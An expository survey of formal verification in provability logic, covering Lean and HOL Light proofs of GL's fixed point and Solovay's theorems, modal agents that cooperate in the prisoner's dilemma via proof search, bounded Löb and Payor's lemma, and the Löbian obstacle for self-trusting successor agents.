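The models help show why the box matters. A world's rank is the length of the longest chain of worlds leading on from it, so a world that sees nothing has rank 0. At rank 0 every boxed formula is true, so the truth value of A(p) does not depend on p, and the equation p ↔ A(p) determines whether p is true there. At rank 1 the truth of a boxed formula depends only on worlds of rank 0, where p already has a value, and each higher rank is likewise determined by the ranks below it. For Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p, p is false at rank 0 and true at every higher rank, exactly as ¬□⊥ is. For Henkin's equation, p is true at every rank.

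If A(p) begins with □, a shortcut for finding the fixed point is to replace p with ⊤, or with ⊥ if A(p) begins with ◇ (short for ¬□¬). All three examples have one of these forms, because ¬□p is equivalent to ◇¬p. The sentence ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem has neither form, since it satisfies p ↔ (□p → q) with ψ for p and σ for q. The fixed point in this case is □q → q, as one can check with the third example, so ψ is equivalent to □σ → σ, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem.

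### The proof in Lean

Saitou and Noguchi checked the full theorem, for every A(p) that meets the condition, and assumed nothing else. Their proof starts from a sequent calculus, a system for writing proofs as trees. Each line of a tree has the form Γ ⇒ Δ, where Γ and Δ are finite sets of formulas, and it means that if everything in Γ is true then something in Δ is. The only rule for □ is this one, in which □Γ is the set of formulas □B for B in Γ:

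- From □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ ⇒ □A.

To prove □A, one has to prove A, and may assume □A while doing so. The extra assumption comes from Löb's axiom. For instance, the sequent □(□A → A) ⇒ □A follows from □A, □A → A, □(□A → A) ⇒ A, which holds by modus ponens.

The cut rule permits lemmas. If one line proves A and another assumes A, the rule combines them into a line without A. Modus ponens is a case of cut, so to match GL the calculus needs either the cut rule or a proof that the rule is unnecessary. The later steps require the second option, called cut elimination, because every formula in a proof tree is guaranteed to be part of the last line only if the tree has no cuts.

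Saitou and Noguchi used models to show that cuts can be eliminated. Anything provable with cuts is true in all finite models, and anything true in all finite models has a proof without cuts. This shows that a cut-free proof exists but gives no procedure for transforming the original proof into one. Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito had already checked such a procedure in Rocq in 2021. Logicians had disagreed for years about whether the known procedures for GL always terminate, and Saitou and Noguchi credit the Rocq proof with helping to settle the matter. In a related Rocq project on a stronger form of interpolation, Férée and colleagues found and repaired a gap in the published proof for GL.

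By Craig's interpolation theorem, if GL proves A → B, then there is a formula C, containing only variables that A and B share, such that GL proves A → C and C → B. For example, GL proves □(p ∧ q) → □(q ∨ r), and □q is an interpolant. The proof works from the leaves of a cut-free proof tree down, building an interpolant for each line from those for the lines above it. The tree must be cut-free because the lemma in a cut might contain variables that do not appear further down.

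**The fixed point.** Take a new variable p′ and write ⊡B for B ∧ □B. If p and p′ obey the same equation, they have the same truth value at every world, by the argument about ranks. GL therefore proves

⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ p → (⊡(p′ ↔ A(p′)) → p′).

The left side doesn't contain p′ and the right side doesn't contain p, so an interpolant D contains neither. Wherever p obeys its equation, p implies D. Also, D implies any p′ that obeys the equation, and p itself is one. So D is equivalent to p wherever p obeys its equation. In any model we can choose the values of p, rank by rank, so that it does, and then D ↔ A(D) is true there because p ↔ A(p) is. By completeness GL proves it. (This is a standard way to get from interpolation to fixed points. The statement in Lean also has a spare variable, which serves as a placeholder in the construction.)

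The Lean development can compute interpolants and fixed points, but only from a sequent calculus derivation tree that a person has entered by hand. An argument about models can show that GL proves a formula, but it does not produce a tree to compute from. This restriction is serious in practice, so someone who wants the fixed point of a particular formula will usually do better to find a candidate on paper, with the shortcut or by working through the ranks, and use Lean only to confirm it.

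Gignoux's 2026 master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, which Saitou and Noguchi discuss, proves the theorem in Lean for the special case of formulas that begin with □ or ◇. Gignoux needed this case as a lemma for another proof of interpolation, one that uses infinitely deep proof trees. Gignoux verifies the fixed point in models, and the interpolants come from a function that Lean cannot run. The special case covers all three examples above, but many useful formulas combine several boxed parts with "and", "or" and "not", and these need the general theorem.

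### Letting the machine find the proof

Confirming a candidate fixed point means proving a formula of GL, which a program can do automatically. In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) built such a program on top of their completeness theorem.

The completeness theorem gives a decision procedure in principle, because a formula of size n that GL does not prove fails in some model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, but checking all such models would be far too slow. Maggesi and Perini Brogi also tried applying the theorem and leaving the rest to HOL Light's general automation. This worked for a few simple formulas but failed on □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, one of the simplest instances of Löb's axiom.

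They turned instead to a calculus by Sara Negri whose lines mention worlds explicitly, with expressions for "A is true at x" and "x sees y". To prove □A at x, one introduces a new world y that x sees, assumes □A at y, and proves A at y. Take the formalized second incompleteness theorem, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. In slightly simplified form, the search runs as follows:

1. Suppose that □¬□⊥ is true at a world w. The goal is to prove □⊥ at w.
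2. Introduce a world y that w sees, and assume □⊥ at y. The goal is now ⊥ at y.
3. Since w sees y, step 1 gives ¬□⊥ at y, which contradicts the assumption.

When the search succeeds, HOL Light produces a theorem that GL proves the formula. When it fails, the program prints the facts left over at the point where it got stuck, from which the user can construct a countermodel. As a test, the program proved again the 56 lemmas that Maggesi and Perini Brogi had previously derived by hand, and took about 3.5 seconds for all of them. It also proved that Gödel's sentence is undecidable unless PA proves its own inconsistency, in the form

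□(p ↔ ¬□p) ∧ ¬□□⊥ → ¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p.

Maggesi and Perini Brogi describe the program as a prototype that is somewhat naive in terms of efficiency, and they had not yet measured its performance on a standard set of problems. A successor project, Bilotta's HOLMS, has since produced a similar prover for Grzegorczyk logic, in which □ can stand for "provable and true".

A yes from this program is more trustworthy than a no, because every yes is a theorem that the HOL Light kernel has checked. A no depends on Negri's pen-and-paper proof that the search always terminates and that a failed search yields a countermodel, and on the program following her method correctly. The 2022 version does not check its countermodels, but a user can easily do so by evaluating the formula in the countermodel, which is finite.

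Saitou and Noguchi also defined Negri's search in Lean. Lean accepts a recursive definition of this kind only with a proof that the recursion ends, so termination is machine-checked in their version. However, the way they had to prove termination prevents anyone from running the search as a tactic. The Lean version therefore has the stronger guarantee of termination, but HOL Light is the better choice for proving formulas of GL, as Saitou and Noguchi acknowledge.

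### From modal logic to arithmetic

The results so far are about GL, and turning them into results about what PA proves takes another theorem. It covers any theory T of the kind for which Saitou and Noguchi proved Löb's theorem, as long as T is also Σ₁-sound, which means that every Σ₁ sentence it proves is true. PA is one such theory. Assigning a sentence of arithmetic to each variable and reading □ as T's provability predicate translates every modal formula A into a sentence A* of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves A exactly when T proves A* for every such assignment.

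One direction is easy because every axiom and rule of GL has its counterpart in T, so T proves the translation of whatever GL proves. The other direction requires, for every formula A that GL does not prove, a translation of A that T does not prove. Solovay constructed such a translation by embedding a countermodel of A in arithmetic.

The construction starts with a finite model in which A is false at the root, a world that sees all the others. We number the worlds 1 to n, with 1 for the root, and add a world 0 that sees all of them. A token starts at 0, and we go through all proofs in T in order. Whenever we come to a proof that the token does not end up at y, and the token's current world sees y, we move it to y. The token can never return to a world it has left, so it must end up somewhere. Sᵢ is the sentence "the token ends up at i".

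The definition is circular, because the token's path depends on proofs about where the path ends. The diagonal lemma takes care of this, and Saitou and Noguchi checked a version of it that provides several sentences at once, each of which may mention all the others. Two facts about the token make the embedding work:

- If it stops at i, and i sees j, then T does not prove ¬Sⱼ. Otherwise the token would have moved on to j.
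- If it stops at i and i is not 0, then T proves that it stops at a world that i sees. This is because the token moved to i only after a proof of ¬Sᵢ, and T can verify that it got there.

The translation * sends each variable p to the sentence "the token stops at one of the worlds 1 to n where p is true". Induction on the structure of a formula B then shows that, for every i from 1 to n, T proves Sᵢ → B* if B is true at i, and Sᵢ → ¬B* if B is false at i. In particular, T proves S₁ → ¬A*, so if T proved A*, it would prove ¬S₁.

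The token never leaves 0. If it stopped at some other world i, T would prove that it moves on from i. That is a Σ₁ sentence, so it would have to be true, which contradicts the token stopping at i. Since the token stays at 0, and 1 is accessible from 0, T does not prove ¬S₁. Hence T does not prove A*.

The construction needs a countermodel with a root, which is slightly more than the HOL Light completeness theorem provides, so Saitou and Noguchi also proved completeness for models with roots. As far as they know, their April 2025 proof was the first machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem. The proof also covers theories that are not Σ₁-sound. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency, and its provability logic is GL with □⊥ added.

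With Solovay's theorem, a small modal calculation can replace a long argument about codes of proofs. Consider

□(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p).

GL does not prove the formula. In one countermodel, the root sees two worlds, one where p is true and one where p is false, and neither of these sees any world. So for some sentence σ, PA does not prove the translation that replaces p with σ. A formula without variables has only one translation, and PA proves it exactly when GL proves the formula. The formulas that determine how two modal agents play against each other have no variables.

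The program that finds proofs is in HOL Light, but Solovay's theorem is in Lean. So someone who wants a fully machine-checked fact about PA currently has to prove the modal formula again in Lean or enter the countermodel there. Saitou and Noguchi made entering a countermodel easier by stating completeness for models whose worlds are the numbers 0 to n − 1.

### Which logics of provability are there?

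GL is the logic of what T proves about provability in T. Other modal logics describe what another theory U proves about provability in T, or which statements about provability in T are true. Lev Beklemishev completed the classification of all these logics, and Saitou and Noguchi have checked it in Lean. They chose the strategy and wrote the formal statements, but left most of the proofs to Anthropic's Claude.

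If we ask for the modal formulas whose translations are all true, there are only four cases:

- If T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the logic is S. This is GL plus □A → A for every A, but without the necessitation rule for the new axioms.
- If T is Σ₁-sound but not sound, the logic is D. It has ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) in place of □A → A.
- If T is not Σ₁-sound, but proves none of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, the logic is GL plus □□⊥ → □⊥, □□□⊥ → □□⊥ and all the others in this series, together with □⊥ → ⊥.
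- If T does prove one of them, the logic depends only on which is the first.

The formula with the three-world countermodel is an instance of D's second axiom, so all its translations are true when T is PA, although PA does not prove all of them.

Two statements in this part of the library still contain a `sorry`. The first is that D is the logic of what T plus its reflection principle for Σ₁ sentences proves about provability in T. Its proof still needs partial truth definitions. The second is a uniform version of Solovay's theorem. Solovay's construction produces a new translation for each formula that GL does not prove, while in the uniform version a single choice of sentences for the variables works for all of these formulas. The uniform version would add nothing for formulas without variables, because every choice gives them the same translation. The classification theorem does not depend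 on either statement.

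## Have the proofs that programs can cooperate been machine-checked?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so in a single round two rational players both defect and get 0 each instead of 2. This changes when the players are programs that can read each other's source code, because a program can then make its move depend on what the other will do.

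The simplest way for a program to use its opponent's code is to cooperate if that code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of such a program cooperate and nobody can exploit them, but adding a comment to one copy is enough to make them defect, as the mathematician Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, since two programs that simulate each other never finish. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues therefore had the programs search for proofs about each other.

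### Modal agents

Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and □ for provability in PA. These formulas define four programs, where X is any opponent:

- CooperateBot: CB(X) ↔ ⊤
- DefectBot: DB(X) ↔ ⊥
- FairBot: FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
- PrudentBot: PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, but it cooperates even with CooperateBot, where it could safely have defected and earned 3 points instead of 2. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It looks for this second proof in a stronger theory, PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. (PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.)

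All four are modal agents. A modal agent's move against X is given by a modal formula in which every variable is inside a box. The variables represent X's moves against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, which for PrudentBot includes DefectBot. Modal agents respond only to what their opponents provably do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. The program that looks for an identical copy of itself is not a modal agent.

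### Working out a match

Suppose two FairBots play each other. Let p be the sentence that the first cooperates and q the sentence that the second does. Then p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. If p ∧ q is provable, then p and q are each provable, so by these equivalences both are true. PA therefore proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), and by Löb's theorem it proves p ∧ q. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

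**FairBot against DefectBot.** Now q is ⊥, so p ↔ □⊥. In a finite model, □⊥ is true at worlds of rank 0, which see no other world, and false at every higher rank. To turn this into a move, we need three facts about formulas without variables:

- PA proves the formula if it is true at every rank.
- PA+n proves it if it is true at rank n and every higher rank.
- Its truth value stops changing at some rank, and the value it settles on is its truth value for the natural numbers.

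The first two follow from Solovay's theorem. The third holds because every such formula is equivalent to a combination of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. These are all false if PA is sound, and they become false one by one as the rank increases. So p is false and FairBot defects. PA+1 can prove this, but PA cannot, because ¬p is equivalent to PA's consistency.

**PrudentBot against FairBot.** Let p mean that PrudentBot cooperates and q that FairBot cooperates, so q ↔ □p. As we just saw, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, so PrudentBot's second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true. This leaves p ↔ □q, so the two programs cooperate for the same reason two FairBots do.

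The match also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If it looked for both proofs in PA, its second condition against FairBot would be □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. Then p would be equivalent to □q ∧ □⊥, so p would be false from rank 1 on, q would be false from rank 2 on, and both programs would defect.

| Match | First program's move | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
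| FairBot against FairBot | ⊤ | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | true | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | ⊤ | true | true | true | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | true | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | true | true | false | defects |

Every match between two given modal agents is a question that a decision procedure for GL can settle. For two FairBots, one asks whether GL proves

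⊡(p ↔ □q) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ □p) → p ∧ q,

where ⊡B again stands for B ∧ □B. The HOL Light program of Maggesi and Perini Brogi takes formulas of this kind. To confirm that a program defects, one asks for ¬□…□⊥ → ¬p with enough boxes. Two of the six people behind the 2014 paper had already written a program that checked its results, but no kernel checked that program.

### From single matches to general theorems

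A decision procedure can't handle statements about all modal agents. Barasz and colleagues proved several of these on paper. One is that the formulas of two modal agents always determine how they play against each other. Another is that any modal agent that looks only at its opponent's move against itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. Let φ be the formula of such an agent X, and let X(FB) mean that X cooperates with FairBot. X's move is φ(⊤) against CooperateBot and φ(□X(FB)) against FairBot. If PA proves X(FB), it also proves □X(FB), so the two moves are equivalent. PrudentBot therefore has to check its opponent's move against a third program to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

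To prove such theorems about actual programs, and not just about modal formulas, one needs three things beyond GL's fixed point theorem.

- **Simultaneous fixed points.** The moves of two agents are defined in terms of each other, while the theorem that Saitou and Noguchi checked is about one equation. This should be easy to fix. Substituting one agent's equation into the other's gives a single equation in which every p is still boxed, and one can deal with the simpler agents first.
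- **A link from formulas to programs.** In the 2014 paper an agent is a formula of arithmetic with one free variable, and X(Y) is the result of putting Y's code into X. FairBot's formula mentions its own code, so one needs a diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable, and then a proof in PA that FairBot satisfies its equation against every opponent.
- **Other theories.** PA+1 causes no difficulty, because "PA+1 proves σ" can be expressed as □(¬□⊥ → σ). But FairBots that use different theories can also cooperate, even if one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. It is enough that both theories prove everything that some common theory proves, and that the common theory can prove this. A general proof needs a separate box for each theory, and GL has only one.

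The 2014 paper only sketches the proof of one claim, in a footnote about a family of increasingly slow versions of FairBot. The claim implies that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will cooperate with only finitely many of these versions. Barasz and colleagues left out the full proof because it had grown too long.

### The Agda and Lean versions

In Agda, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, checked the core of the FairBot argument. Instead of arithmetic they used small programming languages defined inside Agda, in which a sentence is a type, a proof is a program of that type, and □A is the type of syntax trees of programs of type A. They proved Löb's theorem in three versions, each with less built into the language:

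1. Löb's theorem is itself a rule of the language. The proof takes twelve lines and shows only that adding the rule is consistent.
2. The language has a built-in quine, a type defined in terms of its own syntax tree. This does the work of the diagonal lemma, and Löb's theorem follows in about a hundred lines.
3. The quine is constructed from a simpler built-in operation that turns a syntax tree into a syntax tree for that syntax tree.

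They left eliminating the last operation for future work. The proofs are about concrete languages, so they count as grade 3, but the languages were designed with built-in rules that one would have to prove when working in arithmetic.

Their section on the prisoner's dilemma defines a general type of programs that read each other's code. It proves that DefectBot never cooperates and that CooperateBot always does. It also defines FairBot, but leaves the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise. An appendix proves this in a simpler language that has Löb's axiom as a rule and no general type of programs. Its theorem is that if □A → B and □B → A are provable, then so are A and B. The proof differs slightly from the one above. □A → B gives □□A → □B, and since □A implies □□A, □A implies □B, which in turn implies A. Löb's theorem then gives A, and B follows in the same way. The theorem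 is about any two sentences A and B, so the step from programs to formulas is missing.

ModalAgents, a 2026 Lean project by Berns, covers the modal agents of the 2014 paper, according to Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They call the project the closest earlier work to their own but describe it only briefly, as a mechanization with unbounded provability, so it is unclear which of the general theorems it includes.

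### Payor's lemma

Programs can also be designed to cooperate using a lemma by James Payor instead of Löb's theorem. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma with a group of agents, where x is the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates".

Payor's lemma: if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

The proof has five steps:

1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
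3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by D1.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

Here is the same proof in Lean, in the style of the earlier proof of Löb's theorem:

```lean
theorem payor {S : Type} (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S) (T : S → Prop)
    (mp : ∀ {a b}, T (imp a b) → T a → T b)
    (k : ∀ a b, T (imp a (imp b a)))
    (s : ∀ a b c, T (imp (imp a (imp b c)) (imp (imp a b) (imp a c))))
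    (D1 : ∀ {a}, T a → T (box a))
    (D2 : ∀ a b, T (imp (box (imp a b)) (imp (box a) (box b))))
    {x : S} (h : T (imp (box (imp (box x) x)) x)) : T x :=
  have l1 : T (imp x (imp (box x) x)) := k _ _
  have l2 : T (imp (box x) (box (imp (box x) x))) := mp (D2 _ _) (D1 l1)
  have l3 : T (imp (box x) x) := mp (mp (s _ _ _) (mp (k _ _) h)) l2
  mp h (D1 l3)
```

The lemma drops two hypotheses of the earlier theorem: D3, which is the hardest condition to prove in arithmetic, and the diagonal sentence. Löb's proof needs an auxiliary sentence ψ that refers to itself, but here the assumption about x already has the required form. The lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, that is, every logic with K and the necessitation rule, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes. A reader's comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the post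 in which Critch introduced the lemma, shows this with models. Suppose x is false at some world. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is false there too, so that world sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world where x is false, which contradicts □x at v. This argument works for any relation between worlds, with or without loops.

Payor's lemma can be proved with fewer tools than Löb's theorem because it assumes more. Löb's theorem assumes only □x → x, which Payor's proof derives on line 3 from a stronger assumption. FairBots satisfy Löb's assumption but do not directly satisfy Payor's, so using the lemma requires different agents, such as ones that each cooperate when they can prove □x → x. Then x is equivalent to □(□x → x), and by the lemma everyone cooperates. In PA these agents behave like a group version of FairBot, because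 □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent by the formalized Löb's theorem. The difference matters where Löb's theorem fails, as it does in some theories that assign probabilities to sentences about themselves. According to the post, proofs of cooperation by this route are also about a third as long.

### Counting the length of proofs

The FairBot described so far can't be run, since it would search forever when there is no proof to find. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", instead searches through all proofs of at most k symbols and cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates with it. It is not obvious that two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate. Each needs to find a proof of at most k symbols that the other's search through such proofs succeeds, which looks like an infinite regress.

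Critch's 2016 paper resolves this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □ₖσ for "σ has a proof of at most k symbols". Simply replacing □ with □ₖ in Löb's theorem would make it false. For any fixed k, PA can go through the finitely many candidates and verify that none of them proves ⊥, so it proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥, but it doesn't prove ⊥. Critch's theorem is instead about a sentence σ(k) that depends on k. If PA proves, as one general law, that □ₖσ(k) → σ(k) for all large k, then PA also proves σ(k) for all large k. (In the full version the bound can be another function of k, as long as it grows fast enough compared with the number of symbols needed to write k.)

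Let σ(k) be the sentence that two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate. From the program's code, PA can prove □ₖσ(k) → σ(k) for all k, so by the theorem it has a single proof that σ(k) holds for every k above some threshold. A proof for a particular k adds only a few lines that substitute the number into this general result, and those lines are about as long as the number written out a few times. When k is large, the whole proof is far shorter than k, so both programs find it.

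In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe the proof of the bounded theorem as similar in structure to the usual proof of Löb's theorem. Both use a sentence Ψ that refers to its own provability, but in the bounded version one also has to track proof lengths at every step. For instance, combining a proof of σ → π with a proof of σ gives a proof of π slightly longer than the two together, and one has to show that this length stays within the limit. They find Ψ hard to relate to what the agents do, and conjecture that a more direct argument exists, built around a proof that refers to itself as a whole.

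Duclaux and colleagues checked bounded Löb and the cooperation of two DupocBots in Lean. They started from Saitou and Noguchi's library, whose provability predicate places no limit on the length of a derivation, and added a count of the symbols in each derivation. Programs are concrete objects with codes in arithmetic, so the link from formulas to programs is also checked. The search is far too long to run, so they prove what each program does instead of executing it. Saitou and Noguchi's method shows that derivations exist without showing how long they are. This is enough for a theorem about all sufficiently large k, because any derivation of fixed length is eventually shorter than k.

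The project has about 159,000 lines, no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and statements. Someone who trusts the underlying library has to read ten more definitions to know what the theorems are about. Duclaux and colleagues believe this is the first mechanization of the subject with limits on proof length. However, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also claims a first Lean formalization in its abstract. The abstract mentions manually written proofs and nine programs that use bounded proof search. Unless the two are stages of one project, one of these claims needs to be qualified.

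The Lean work has also produced new mathematics. The 2022 paper left open what happens when DupocBot(k) meets its counterpart CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, in programs and proofs alike. The swap turns each program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged, so the two must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. The argument needs a proof system that treats the two moves alike, and they built theirs that way. In a system that codes one move as 0 and the other as 1, proofs about the two moves could differ in length, and the argument would not apply as it stands. They also refuted one of the examples in the 2022 paper.

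Of the 36 pairings in their main library of eight programs, counting each program against itself, 34 have a proven outcome. In the other two, DupocBot would have to prove within its limit that some search for a proof fails. One of the two opponents, DBot, simulates other programs instead of searching for proofs, and within the library it cooperates exactly with the programs that defect against DefectBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot only because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search fails. PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by using PA+1, but a program with limited proof search can only raise the limit. The failure of a search can't always be proved within that search's own limit. For example, a program could look for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds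 one, and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof that it defects fits within the limit, since the search would have found it.

Nobody knows how much longer such a certificate must be. That depends on how many symbols a theory needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length up to n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed on paper that the number is at least nᵋ for some ε > 0, but it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot succeeded in either of the two remaining matches for some large k, the theory would have a proof of about k symbols that it has no contradiction of length up to about k. Duclaux and colleagues checked this implication in Lean, and for each of the two matches they proved that there is one outcome if DupocBot finds its proof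 and another if it does not.

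## What has been machine-checked about an agent trusting its successor's proofs?

FairBot and its relatives only have to predict a single move, but an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor has to rely on proofs that the successor has not found yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" means that an agent approves a successor of its own kind, which can approve another, and so on.

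Suppose an agent takes an action b only if it has a proof in a theory T of S(b), the statement that b is safe. The agent considers building a successor that is faster and better informed but follows the same rule with the same T. It can't work out in advance what the successor will do, or it would not need one. In his slides on reflective reasoning, Kumar (2017) makes the general point that one can reason only abstractly about a more powerful reasoner. The agent does know that the successor will do b only if T proves S(b), written □S(b). To show that building the successor is safe, the agent has to infer S(b) from □S(b) for every b that the successor might do.

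By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if it proves S(b). If T proved this implication for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. (For the same reason, no consistent T proves □σ → σ for every σ.) So the agent can approve the successor only by proving all of its possible actions safe beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building it.

Giving each successor a weaker theory lets an agent approve it, but the chain of successors must eventually end. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves σ, then σ" for every σ. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on down to the agent that uses T₀, which can't approve any successor. Starting with a stronger theory in the sequence only delays this. Turing and Feferman continued the sequence past the finite numbers, but the chain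 still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. It is also odd for a self-improving agent to have to reason in a weaker theory after every improvement.

### Does the agent need such a proof?

One objection is that the obstacle comes from a poor definition of trust, since a definition by which agents fail to trust themselves must be wrong. An agent that reasons in T already acts on T's proofs without any proof in T that T is sound. A proof in T is equally good whoever found it, so the agent should rely on its successor's proofs as it relies on its own. On this view, soundness is a claim about how T's sentences relate to the world, which the agent has to believe but can't expect to state in T.

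When a critic of the problem argued this in an online discussion, someone replied that the belief has to affect the agent's decisions somehow. Adding "T is sound" to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory T′. An agent with T′ can trust agents that use T but not agents that use T′, so it still can't approve a copy of itself. Without the added axiom, the agent is the one from the 2013 paper, and the theorem applies to it whatever "trust" means. The person who replied later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition that forces the obstacle, since the paper claims only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one.

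The objection seems right about finished proofs. If the successor gives the agent a proof in T, the agent can check it and act on it. But the agent has to decide whether to build the successor before there are any proofs to check, and its rule requires a proof that building it is safe. The agent can't derive that proof from a belief that it never uses in proofs.

One could change the rule instead. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. It could accept an update if the update is proved safe until the next replacement and a comparison of the code shows that the replacement mechanism is unchanged. People would then have to verify the mechanism only once, from outside. This is enough if the mechanism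 never needs to change, but if updates may change it, the proof has to cover whatever the new mechanism will accept, which brings back the same obstacle.

### Higher-order logic inside higher-order logic

Fallenstein (who also worked on the Agda proof of Löb's theorem) and Kumar used the proof assistant HOL4 to implement a way around the obstacle. They built on earlier work by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* had defined higher-order logic (HOL) inside HOL4, which gives two copies of the logic. In inner HOL, sentences and proofs are data, and a constant such as the successor function is just the name "Suc" in a tree of symbols. Outer HOL is the logic used to prove theorems about these trees.

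Kumar and colleagues interpret each inner type as a non-empty set and each inner term as an element of such a set. They proved that every sentence provable in inner HOL is true in every model, that is, under every interpretation of its constants that satisfies the axioms. Their proof covers the rules for defining new constants and types, which Harrison's earlier verification in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* left out. They also produced a version of HOL Light's kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a formal semantics, and proved that any theorem it returns is valid. A self-replacing system would also need a proof that its checker is correct, since it runs that program and not an abstract logic.

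The interpretation needs a universe of sets. Kumar and colleagues use an arbitrary type µ with a membership relation that they assume satisfies Zermelo's axioms of extensionality, separation, power set, union and pairing. These assumptions are hypotheses of their theorems, so they add no axioms to HOL. To show that the hypotheses are consistent, they use the natural numbers as a universe, with membership given by Ackermann's coding of finite sets as numbers.

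With this universe, HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent. The consistency proof for full HOL also needs µ to contain an infinite set, which Kumar and colleagues keep as a separate hypothesis. HOL can't prove that any type meets all these conditions, because it would then prove its own consistency.

### From "provable" to "true"

The agent needs more than truth in every model. Suppose it has a proof of an inner sentence about Safe. The inner sentence contains only the name "Safe", which a model may interpret as any relation of the right type. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote a program that builds, for a given sentence, a model in which every name has its outer meaning:

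1. It maps the values of each outer type one-to-one to sets in µ, so that every number, for example, has a counterpart there.
2. It replays the outer definitions in inner HOL and interprets each defined constant as the counterpart of the original.
3. It goes through the sentence from the smallest parts up. For each part it proves that the inner expression denotes the counterpart of the outer one.
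4. It combines the result with the soundness theorem. If inner HOL proves the sentence, the sentence is true in this model, and so it is true in outer HOL.

The program consists of about 1,800 lines of ML code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof. It produces a separate theorem for each sentence or family of sentences. A single theorem about all sentences would require outer HOL to define truth for its own sentences, which Tarski's theorem rules out. For a relation Safe(t, v) between numbers, the program produces this theorem:

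- Suppose µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than HOL's type of individuals. Then for every v, if HOL proves "Safe(t, v) for all t", then Safe(t, v) holds for all t.

A strongly inaccessible µ is uncountable. Any set smaller than µ has a power set smaller than µ, and the union of fewer than µ sets, each smaller than µ, is also smaller than µ. Fallenstein and Kumar proved that such a µ has a membership relation satisfying all the axioms above, including infinity. This assumption is stronger than they needed, but set theorists have studied it for a long time, which makes it easier to judge than a custom list of conditions.

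Their simplest example takes Safe(t, v) to mean v ≠ t + 1. For v = 0 this holds for all t. For v = 1 it fails at t = 0, and the theorem then amounts to the claim that HOL does not prove a particular falsehood. By Löb's theorem, HOL could prove that claim without the assumption about µ only if it also proved the falsehood.

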